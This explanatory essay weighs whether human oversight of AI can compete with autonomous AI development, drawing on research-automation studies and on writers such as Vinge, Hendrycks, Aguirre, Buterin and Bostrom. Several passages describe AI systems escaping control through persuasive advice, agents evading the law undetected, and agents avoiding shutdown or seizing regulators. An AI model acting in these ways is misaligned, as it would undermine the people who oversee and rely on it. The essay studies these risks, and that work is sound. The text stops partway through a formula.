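# Whether a slower, human-centred path to advanced technology can compete with a faster autonomous one

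## The two paths and what it means to compete

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now take a research project from a rough idea to a written paper, and people disagree about how much of that work to hand over to them. On the autonomous path, AI systems plan, act and improve technology with little or no human approval. On the human-centred path, people keep making the consequential decisions, even when that slows the work. Supporters of the human-centred path think staying in charge is worth the lost speed. Critics reply that nobody can accept the delay for long, because they will fall behind competitors who don't wait for human decisions.

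*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that can run from idea to finished paper on its own or wait for a researcher to approve each stage. The paper compares different levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. Without human involvement, the system produced valid papers on eight topics, and two of them reached the pass mark of 5 out of 10. With approval at every stage, it produced valid papers on all ten, and five passed. The mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.19, so supervision helped, though not enormously. The system did better still when people gave guidance only at six important points, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment. The mean score was then 7.27, and seven of eight valid papers passed.

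The human contribution is easy to see in one of the ten topics, a comparison of ways to do cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. Without human input, the system wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had a bias of exactly zero. An automatic check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements, even though the experiment had failed to distinguish the methods. In the guided run, a person told the system to check whether the methods differed, and the final paper reported differences.

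These scores leave out speed, which is the unsupervised laboratory's advantage. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), AI agents ran whole studies with human participants in hours, rather than the weeks or months a research team would usually need, for about $114 per study, excluding recruitment. The system in *ScientistTwo* (2026) took two to three days on average to complete a full research cycle, and in its builders' own evaluation, nine experienced reviewers rated its papers about as highly as human ones overall. Keeping a person involved also limits how many projects can run at once, because frequent intervention caps the number one scientist can supervise (*SciΠvot*, 2026).

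If the ten topics are a fair guide, the unsupervised laboratory would need 25 projects to get the five passing papers that the fully supervised one gets from ten. A laboratory that never waits may easily run the extra projects, but it would also produce fifteen failing papers where the other produces five, and a person or an automated system would have to separate the passing papers from the failing ones. Automated checks can do part of this, but adding a new rule for each observed failure lengthens the list of instructions, and models follow a long list less reliably than a short one, according to *SciΠvot*.

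### Where the line between the paths runs

The two laboratories own the same machine but give it different permissions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can generally choose how autonomous a system is separately from how capable it is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, while a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

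*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other scales that grade an agent by its performance on tasks or by its own role in the exchange. The user's role is a more useful measure here because the dispute is about what people still decide. It also shows how little a system can need to change to move from one path to the other. The research system in *Agent Laboratory* (2025) has an autonomous mode and a co-pilot mode. The co-pilot mode adds a checkpoint after each subtask, where a person either lets the work continue or sends it back with notes.

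A checkpoint is an example of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must judge or approve a step before it takes effect. Such an arrangement belongs to the human-centred path only if the person can refuse the step and has a basis for deciding whether to. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. They also compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a simple approval from its user, and conclude that the risks are similar. A laboratory whose scientist clicks "approve" without reading is still on the autonomous path.

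That requirement gets harder to meet as AI improves. Much of the argument is about future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. A person reviewing such a system might not understand what she was reviewing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when information is too complex for the user to understand, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Human involvement then lowers quality as well as taking time, the opposite of what happened in the cross-validation study.

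### Three forms of the slower path

People who want humans to stay in charge do not all want the same thing, and their proposals lose time in different places.

The most familiar proposal is to use AI as a tool, which only informs or advises people, rather than as an agent, which takes actions itself. A system that reads ten thousand papers and suggests an experiment is a tool, but it becomes an agent if it is given the laboratory's robots and budget and runs the experiment itself. Using AI as a tool adds a little time to every decision, because a person has to make it. The total delay therefore depends on how many decisions people keep, and the study by Liu and colleagues suggests that keeping fewer, well-chosen ones can be better than keeping them all.

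Enhancement, or augmentation in the strict sense, instead raises human mental ability directly, through a brain-computer interface, genetics or brain emulation (running a copy of a brain's workings on a computer). If it worked well enough, the scientist at the checkpoint would no longer be the slow part. But it will take years for any of these methods to deliver a faster or better mind, and until then the unenhanced scientist still has to remain competitive.

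Others propose delaying a technology until people understand it. A laboratory following this course might own a system that could run its experiments unaided, but keep it switched off until somebody could explain failures like the eight identical zeros. With powerful AI, people often need to understand alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its principals, the people it acts for, intend or value. The laboratory loses time in one block but may lose none afterwards, since it can let the system run fast once it understands it. By then, however, rivals may have already done the work.

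The three can be combined. An enhanced scientist would still use tools, and a laboratory could use tools while holding back agents. But an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the others. Proof that unaided people think too slowly would count heavily against the tool proposal, but it would be the best reason to try enhancement.

### Three senses of "compete"

Whether the slower path can compete depends on what counts as competing. A party might have to match its rival's output, keep control over what its own workers and machines produce, or only survive with the power to decide its own affairs (self-rule). People who argue about the two paths often show a loss of output and then conclude, without further argument, that self-rule would be lost too.

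In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes whether human labour can compete from whether human values can. He thinks human labour will lose, because once AI can do everything people do and technology nears its limits, biological humans will almost never be the most efficient choice for a job. But he thinks human values need not lose as a result. His example is a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the work, but the parent's care for the children determines what the work is for, even while the parent is asleep upstairs. In the same way, people might contribute nothing to output and still keep control, provided that the AI systems doing the work are aligned with them. Carlsmith calls this a weird picture with many problems, and adds that values can put their holders at a disadvantage by ruling out some means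 of competing.

Countries are a better example of self-rule without high output. Iceland produces a tiny amount compared with the United States and has no army, yet its parliament makes its laws. It passes the test of self-rule despite completely failing the test of output, but only as long as larger states are unable or unwilling to use their size to rule it. Its allies and international law help to keep them from doing so. People on the human-centred path would be in a similar position if others pulled far ahead of them, and they would need to know what would protect them in the way that allies and international law help protect Iceland.

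The opposite case is also possible. A company's AI systems could write every plan, and its directors could sign the plans unread. Its output might be the best in its industry, but the directors would no longer control the company, despite keeping their titles and never losing to a rival.

Output is hard to dismiss because, in Carlsmith's loose account of competition, winning builds on itself, so a party that wins today has more power and influence with which to win tomorrow. If this effect is strong, a gap in output can grow until the slower party also loses control and self-rule. But the gap may stay limited to output if the effect is weak, or if the slower party can copy what works for the faster one. The strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that agents with good values can do this.

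### Symbiosis and augmentation

The tool form of the human-centred path goes back to two works of the early 1960s. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider supported this with an informal study of his own working hours in 1957, which found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they showed.

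If most research is like that, keeping the person involved adds very little time, because their part takes only a few seconds. But the person's share of the time grows as machines improve. Once a computer does the conversion instantly, those few seconds account for nearly all of the time.

In the founding statement of the human-centred path, Licklider already treated the partnership as a stage that might end. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. From that he reckoned on five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", which left the end date almost entirely open.

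He also saw the mismatch in speed between people and computers. A computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to leave waiting for one person, so he wanted many people to share it. The problem is now reversed, with many machines sharing one person. He noticed that slowness matters more in some settings than in others. He thought business usually moved slowly enough for briefings and conferences, while a military commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

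Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) made a more ambitious case in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the United States Air Force. He wanted to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His opening example is an architect who designs a building at a screen, making every choice himself, while a computer, his "clerk", draws each view, looks up materials and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings. Engelbart's "augmentation" left the brain unchanged and improved what surrounds it, namely physical artifacts, language, methods and training. He doubted that raw intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness, and he saw no need to wait for more intelligent computers before starting.

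Engelbart recommended that the researchers build tools for their own work first, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This part of his plan matters most to the question of speed, because progress on the human-centred path would then compound, as people usually expect of self-improving machines. An autonomous system can do this too. The one that Liu and colleagues built stores lessons from past runs and uses them in later ones. When they switched that mechanism off, the average score fell by about half a point and one topic in ten went unfinished, a fairly small effect for now. Neither design determines which path will compound faster.

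### Four disputed points

The disagreement between the two camps comes down to four points. The first is how much human involvement reduces speed and quality, and whether that loss grows as AI improves. The second is when rivalry forces haste, since a laboratory with no rival close behind can wait for a slow reviewer, but one in a tight race may feel that it cannot. The third is whether a lead, the time by which one developer's capabilities are ahead of the next one's, lets the faster party dominate the slower one or leaves the slower one poorer but still self-governing, as Iceland is. The fourth is whether parties who would all prefer to go slower can agree to do so, check on one another, and stop any party that breaks the agreement.

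## The case that the faster path wins

The case for expecting the autonomous path to win has four premises:

1. AI systems that act without waiting for people get more done in the same time.
2. Getting more done brings wealth, knowledge and military force.
3. Somebody will build such systems, whatever everyone else decides.
4. People who decline to use them will lose influence to people who do.

If all four premises are true, a country or company that keeps humans in charge only ensures that it will lose to one that doesn't. Each premise has real support but depends on an assumption that people often leave unstated.

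### The time spent waiting for people

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. Each further improvement to that part helps less, because the unchanged parts take up a growing share of the total time. The writer Gwern applies this to human oversight in the online essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast.

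Suppose a job takes ten hours, and one of those hours is a scientist's review. If the person takes a share *h* of the original time and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast as before. With *h* at 0.1, that can never exceed ten. When the machine is ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours with the review and 0.9 without it, so a rival who skips the review works about twice as fast. When the machine is a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with the review and five without it, and the rival works twelve times as fast. The scientist still needs only an hour, but waiting for her has become much more expensive. Gwern expects that it will eventually pay to replace people like her even with systems that are worse in many other respects.

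Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than human neurons. At the lower figure, an AI system would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person had. But this compares the speed of components, and a chip may need far more operations than a brain to produce one useful thought. The advantage measured so far is much smaller. The automated laboratories described earlier took hours or days to do work that takes a research team weeks or months, a gain closer to a hundredfold than a millionfold.

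One argument for brain-computer interfaces is that no group of people working tools by hand could hold out against a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. If a scientist left work at five and came back at nine the next morning, the machine would have had the equivalent of almost two years to think. Even excellent tools would not help her much if she had to read their output and decide what to do next.

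All this holds only if the person is the slow part. If the job includes a three-year drug trial, cutting an hour of review saves almost no time, and Amdahl's law is a reason to keep the reviewer. Human oversight therefore slows purely digital work such as trading the most. It slows medicine and construction much less, because they also have to wait for bodies to respond to treatment or concrete to set.

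Trading firms also give up human oversight for speed. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went badly wrong, and argues that no firm in that business could keep many people in its decision loops and stay profitable. When a system fails, people struggle to find the fault before losses mount. Human checks don't always improve quality either. By about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding chess games between teams that combined people and programs.

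### Why agents might also learn better

Agents would have an economic advantage over tools just by saving the human's time. Gwern argues that they will also be more intelligent, in an essay replying to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

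Gwern first argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to give advice and do nothing else. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. Gwern then goes through the points at which a system gains from making its own choices, to show that agents will be better.

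An autonomous system can choose its data. A program that learns from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will probably call everything a dog, and it would do much better if it could select more photographs of cats. Choosing data can also greatly reduce the number of tests a system needs. For example, a system might have to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It would need about 2,000 tests to narrow the answer to one degree if it picked temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range.

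It can also choose which computations to run. Many modern AI systems concentrate on the most relevant parts of a sentence or image, and some work longer on hard problems than on easy ones, so they get better answers from the same amount of computing.

Finally, an agent can choose its experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern's other example is a robot arm. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the collection would have nothing to learn from. An agent can try different movements, keep the best attempt and improve on it.

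The argument is convincing about learning but weaker as an objection to the human-centred path, because most of the choices a program makes while learning are not ones people want to keep for themselves. People can let a program pick its next photograph without losing control of the laboratory, and a program trained as AlphaGo was could be limited to recommending moves to a human player. A cautious developer can let a system choose its data and computations freely while a person controls the robots and the budget.

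Experiments in the outside world are harder to separate in this way. If a person has to approve each of the ten melting tests, the system waits ten times. The person could approve the whole series in advance, but would then be approving tests that nobody had chosen yet. Gwern also warns that a tool that does enough internal planning may develop some of the dangers of an agent, so letting a system control its own computations is not automatically safe.

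### From speed to power

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early account of how faster thinking could change who runs the world. He argued that animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what a plan would do before trying it. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation much faster would accelerate progress again, and could use some of that progress to design still better machines. Vinge called the result the Singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

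He also thought faster minds would be hard to control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use AI only as a tool, because they would be using it for advice.

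Still, Vinge did not think speed was enough. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The prisoners in his house example escape because they are as intelligent as their masters and presumably know what might persuade them, whereas a fast mind that understood people poorly might just produce a lot of bad advice.

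Thinking faster doesn't always create wealth faster, either. A mind can test a bridge design in simulation because engineers already know the relevant physics. It can't test a new drug that way until somebody has measured how the body responds, which takes time. So the premise that speed brings power is most likely to hold where simulations are good or experiments are quick. Elsewhere, a faster thinker would have better ideas about what to try but would still have to wait for the results.

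### Why somebody would build them anyway

Vinge thought intelligence amplification, which uses computers and networks to improve what people can do, was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than autonomous AI. He said the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on what we have should be simpler than working out what we are and then making a machine that does all of it. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

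Making the human-centred path easier would not stop work on the autonomous one. Vinge believed that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought competition would also undermine safety rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

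He had hoped that amplification would at least be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show this. One worry was that it could create a "rather sinister elite" of enhanced people, who would still have the competitive instincts that humans evolved with.

The only ban Vinge discussed comes from Frank Herbert's science-fiction novel *Dune*, so it is weak evidence about real bans. A ban fails in the way he described only if at least one party is able to build the forbidden system, willing to do so and hard to stop. How likely that is depends heavily on the cost of building the system. If a few people with ordinary computers could make a superintelligence, such a party would very likely exist, because only something like a world government could find and stop them all. If it takes an enormous data centre, a small number of governments might be able to enforce the ban. Even a ban that only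 delayed the technology by twenty years would be very valuable to people who wanted to use those years to enhance themselves.

Gwern's version is less absolute. Gwern argues that agents will be popular because people want results more than advice. Drivers, for example, would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it. Regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together, "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. If this is right, restraint is possible but has to be maintained constantly, since a single lapse may be enough for the faster path to win.

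### How people who decline could lose influence

The last premise is that people who stay out will be pushed aside, and Hendrycks supports it with an argument from natural selection. He borrows three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers satisfy all three even though they aren't alive, and AI agents will too, because companies will customise them differently, base new ones on old ones and copy whichever work best.

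In Hendrycks's story, firms check their agents' work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money after months without a mistake. After a year of getting good advertisements from an AI by giving it detailed instructions, one company starts telling it just to produce another campaign. Later the agents get bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. The agents also change. One with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and its rivals' owners will copy it. Hendrycks calls the outcome selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything.

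The three conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them doesn't tell us much about what will spread. Dog breeders also select among variants, and they have produced mostly obedient animals. If customers and courts punish companies whose agents cheat, honest agents may be the ones that spread. Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favour safety but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He points to the shift from Deep Blue, a chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to learning systems whose decisions are much harder to explain. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, though a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

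In his browser example, the losing side had protection. Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer for years by making some websites require it, but people abandoned it anyway, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Institutions that favour human-run firms might likewise delay those firms' defeat by decades without preventing it. The one exception Hendrycks allows is that unprecedented coordination could remove the competition on which selection depends.

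In Hendrycks's story, selfish agents help push humans aside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less. Today, it says, people influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because institutions can't function without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

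American workers receive about 60 per cent of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies produce mostly what people want because people have the money. As AI takes over people's work, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind, and wages shrink as a share of output. Without redistribution of income on a very large scale, people then account for a smaller share of spending, and production shifts towards whatever AI systems and their operators buy.

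Culture has similarly depended on people to sustain it, so an ideology or custom that ruined its community tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, recommend and consume cultural material would weaken this check on harmful culture. They could also find ways to exploit human weaknesses faster than people learned to resist.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare the AI-powered state with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI for policing would need its people even less, and those people would find it harder to protest or rebel.

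These changes reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The faster path could win without benefiting any group of people in the end. A country that stays out may fall behind, but if it adopts autonomous systems to keep up, its citizens may still end up with no real say.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this story leaves out opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as a rumour about a bank can cause a run on it. A society that feared displacement might revolt, or split into groups that adopt AI at different speeds, long before AI could displace anyone.

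That is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as automatic. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that the companies involved would use their growing wealth against such efforts. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely but not that it would be strong enough, and he says himself that his historical comparisons are mainly meant to illustrate possible patterns.

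### An economy with a fast sector

A small example shows how quickly a difference in growth could matter. Suppose a human-run sector starts with 99 per cent of an economy's output and grows by 3 per cent a year, while an autonomous sector starts with 1 per cent and grows by 30 per cent. Setting total output at 100 in the first year, the two are equal when

99 × 1.03^*t* = 1.30^*t*, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 19.7 years.

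| Year | Human-run output | Autonomous output | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |

For the first ten years the economy hardly seems to change, and a government could reasonably regard the autonomous sector as a curiosity. By year 30 that sector is almost the whole economy. Starting with a tenth of the initial share makes little difference, since the sector still catches up after about 30 years instead of 20. The growth rate matters much more. With the original share but growth of 10 per cent a year, catching up would take about 70 years. The example therefore depends mainly on whether 30 per cent growth can last for decades despite limits on energy, land and customers.

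In this example, the human-run sector produces well over twice as much after 30 years as it did at the start. The people in it could be much better off, but their share of the economy falls. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. The example rules out the absolute kind by assuming that human-run output keeps growing at 3 per cent. That assumption would fail if the autonomous sector outbid people for energy and land.

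The table also does not show who owns the autonomous sector. With 92 per cent of output coming from that sector, its growth would make ordinary people enormously rich if they held all the shares, but would concentrate wealth to an extreme degree if a thousand people held them.

A tax could spread the gains without changing who owns the autonomous sector. Suppose that sector reinvests everything it produces and grows in proportion to what it reinvests. A 20 per cent tax on its output would then cut its growth from 30 to 24 per cent a year, and its output would match the human-run sector's after about 25 years instead of 20. In year 30 the tax would bring in 127, a little over half of what the human-run sector produced. From about year 34 it would bring in more than the human-run sector's entire output. Shareholders would slow the autonomous sector by the same amount if they spent a fifth of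 its output instead of reinvesting it.

So people could fall far behind in production and still have a growing income, but it is less clear whether they would keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on government payments depend on the state, while it no longer depends on their work. The experience of oil states partly supports this worry, but Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil and has remained one. People who want to live off a fast sector would probably do better to settle who owns it, and who votes on the tax, while they still produce most of the output.

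They would also need the sector to be subject to their laws. A country can tax companies on its own territory, and its citizens can buy shares in foreign ones if they are allowed to. If the autonomous sector belongs to a rival state that shares nothing, the slower country gets only the human-run output in the table and must contend with a rival that has the autonomous output.

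## The case for keeping humans in charge at a price in speed

A fast autonomous sector makes a country powerful only if the country can still control it. Many people who prefer the slower path doubt that the fastest developers will maintain that control. They also want to run their own affairs, have people make the large plans, and have time to find mistakes before they become permanent. Someone could reject any one of these reasons and still accept a loss of speed because of the others.

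### Winning the race and losing the machine

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that whoever builds it will control it. By AGI he means AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people.

Aguirre describes four ways a race to superintelligence can end. The racers may stop, one may win, they may destroy one another's ability to continue, or several may reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, the first to reach it must prevent the others from getting there too, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack. If several keep going, their hurry leaves little time for the careful work needed to control the AI. He concludes that unless the racers stop, the race will end in catastrophic conflict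 or with AI as the winner.

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does. While she spends one day on a report, they do about five months' work. A superintelligent system would also do things she could not understand at any speed, and he compares the person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws included "do what the fern wants", the fern would have no control over the company.

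Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many settings as the system it controls has ways to vary. He thinks the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". That seems too strong, because a person can set a room's temperature with one dial even though the air can move in countless ways. She only cares about one of the air's properties. The comparison is limited, however, because a superintelligence with its own aims might try to get around its controls.

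So the argument depends on alignment. Carlsmith's sleeping parent doesn't know what the security guard is doing, but she still gets what she wants because the guard is loyal. Aguirre replies that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an advanced AI system care deeply about what people want. Training can teach it how to behave, but a psychopath can also learn this without caring about other people. He is also sceptical of having each AI system align the next, more capable one. In his analogy, the fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company will serve the fern only as far as the people running it happen to care about ferns.

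This argument is strong against a developer who has not solved alignment but much weaker against one who has. Even where it holds, the cautious party isn't safe, because a system that escapes its builder's control can harm people in every country. That is why Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power behind the largest systems everywhere, rather than just advising his own country to slow down.

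### Well-kept pets

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, thinks people could lose something important even if alignment works and superintelligent AI treats everybody kindly. He asked others to name a story about superintelligent AI set in a future they would want to live in, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. People in the Culture are healthy and comfortable and can live as long as they like, which for most is about 400 years. But superintelligent Minds run everything, and the human characters who appear to do important things are usually working for a Mind. Even climbing is dangerous only if the climber asks the Minds not to catch her when she falls and they agree.

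Buterin calls people in this position "pets". He objects that deciding things for ourselves matters even when somebody else would decide them better. Many people already think this about their own country and would not want a foreign power to govern it, even if that power built better hospitals and collected less tax.

*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves. It also discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom to act.

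Delegating decisions seems compatible with agency as long as people can take them back. People willingly let surgeons operate on them and pilots fly them, but a patient can change surgeons in a way that a pet can't change owners. Taking a decision back requires ability as well as permission. Someone who last drove thirty years ago may still have a licence but probably can't drive safely. A society that let AI run its electricity grid for a generation could likewise lose the ability to run it, which is a good reason to keep training engineers even though they are slower than the machines.

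It is also unclear how much of this delegation would be voluntary. Aguirre points out that students use AI because other students do, and artists use it because others would undercut them if they didn't. Each may be making a sensible choice, but together they could end up depending on systems that, like the internet, they cannot turn off, even though none of them chose that outcome.

But stopping a willing adult from delegating would also override her agency. A parent who lets an AI system plan the week may get more time for the things she cares about. So the pets objection supports protecting people's ability to take decisions back much more strongly than it supports making them keep every decision.

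It is also hard to say how much speed is worth giving up for agency. Most people today have little influence over how the world is run, perhaps one vote among tens of millions, so life under the Minds might not feel very different to them. But they would lose the chance to organise to change who is in charge. Some would accept years of slower progress to keep that chance, but a person with an incurable illness might not.

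### Who makes the plan

Buterin also argues that keeping people involved is safer. If human judgement enters at every step, there is less reason to hand high-level planning to AI, and so less chance of a plan that conflicts badly with what people value.

A goal such as "reduce pollution" leaves the means open. Aguirre notes that almost any ambitious goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and influence what others believe, much as companies seeking profit also seek political power. A machine that does all the planning may therefore include steps nobody asked for, such as taking over a regulator. If people do the planning and machines carry out parts of it, a person has to suggest such a step before a machine can start on it. Aguirre therefore favours systems that combine several limited AI components with ordinary software, and whose internal exchanges people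 can follow.

Checking each step can also stop errors from accumulating. If each step in a twenty-step task goes right 97 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 54 per cent of the time. If a reviewer catches and corrects half the errors, the success rate rises to 74 per cent.

If she stops reading, it falls back to 54, and she has good reason to stop if the AI system is good. Aguirre imagines an executive or military commander whose AI system consistently gives excellent advice, and asks when the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Suppose each recommendation takes an hour to check. If one in a hundred is bad, the reviewer works a hundred hours for every bad one she could catch. If one in ten thousand is bad, that rises to about five years of full-time work. Unless a single mistake could be disastrous, she could reasonably approve everything unread.

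Even a careful reviewer may miss a dangerous plan if she sees it one step at a time, because steps such as renting a server, opening a bank account and hiring a courier are harmless on their own. She has a better chance of catching one if she chooses the goal and the main means of reaching it herself. The research system described earlier also did best when people guided it at a few important points. The argument for keeping humans in charge is therefore much stronger for planning than for approval.

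For Aguirre, meaningful control requires more than approval. People should be centrally involved and keep the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Such a guarantee would still protect people after the reviewer had lost interest. It could come from a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs today, but Aguirre admits that doing the same for advanced AI is very ambitious.

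### Time to find mistakes and change our minds

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930. Chemists did not work out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. The layer has since begun to recover. If an autonomous economy had released fifty years' worth of the gases in five, much of the damage would have come before anyone knew about it. Faster science would help find such harms, but some take years to appear.

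People also need time to find mistakes in their values. Many educated Europeans in 1700 accepted slavery. If they had built machines that could enforce their values permanently, later generations could not have abolished it. People today probably have moral beliefs that their descendants would be just as glad to abandon, so giving a superintelligence today's aims with no way to revise them would be risky.

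Aguirre adds that waiting leaves people free to build AGI later. He allows that humanity might one day decide that machines would run the world better, but he wants that decision to follow scientific understanding and a discussion that includes most of the world.

But time doesn't improve people's judgement unless they use the time well. Slavery had lasted for thousands of years by 1700. It ended because enslaved people revolted, campaigners collected evidence and parliaments changed the law. A society that spent a twenty-year pause on entertainment might be no wiser at the end. Some lessons also require practice, and people who had never lived with weaker AI systems would be badly prepared for stronger ones.

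A pause may also become hard to end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares this to someone who resolves to swim but keeps putting off the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may decide to wait a little longer, and do so again at the next one. They could avoid some of this delay by saying in advance what they need to learn and what result would let them continue.

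### What delay costs

The main objection to all four arguments is that people suffer and die while waiting for technology that could help them. Bostrom has examined the harm of delay twice, and his conclusion depends on whose lives he counts.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered everyone who could ever live. A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of people, so even a short delay would lose a huge number of possible lives. Because extinction would lose all of them, he concluded that a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of its future, about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save.

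In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without a medical breakthrough. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

Suppose successful AI would end those deaths and failed AI would kill everybody. Let *d* be the share of people who die during a year's delay, *p*₀ the risk of failure now and *p*₁ the risk a year later. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if

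(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀, which means *p*₀ − *p*₁ > *d*(1 − *p*₁).

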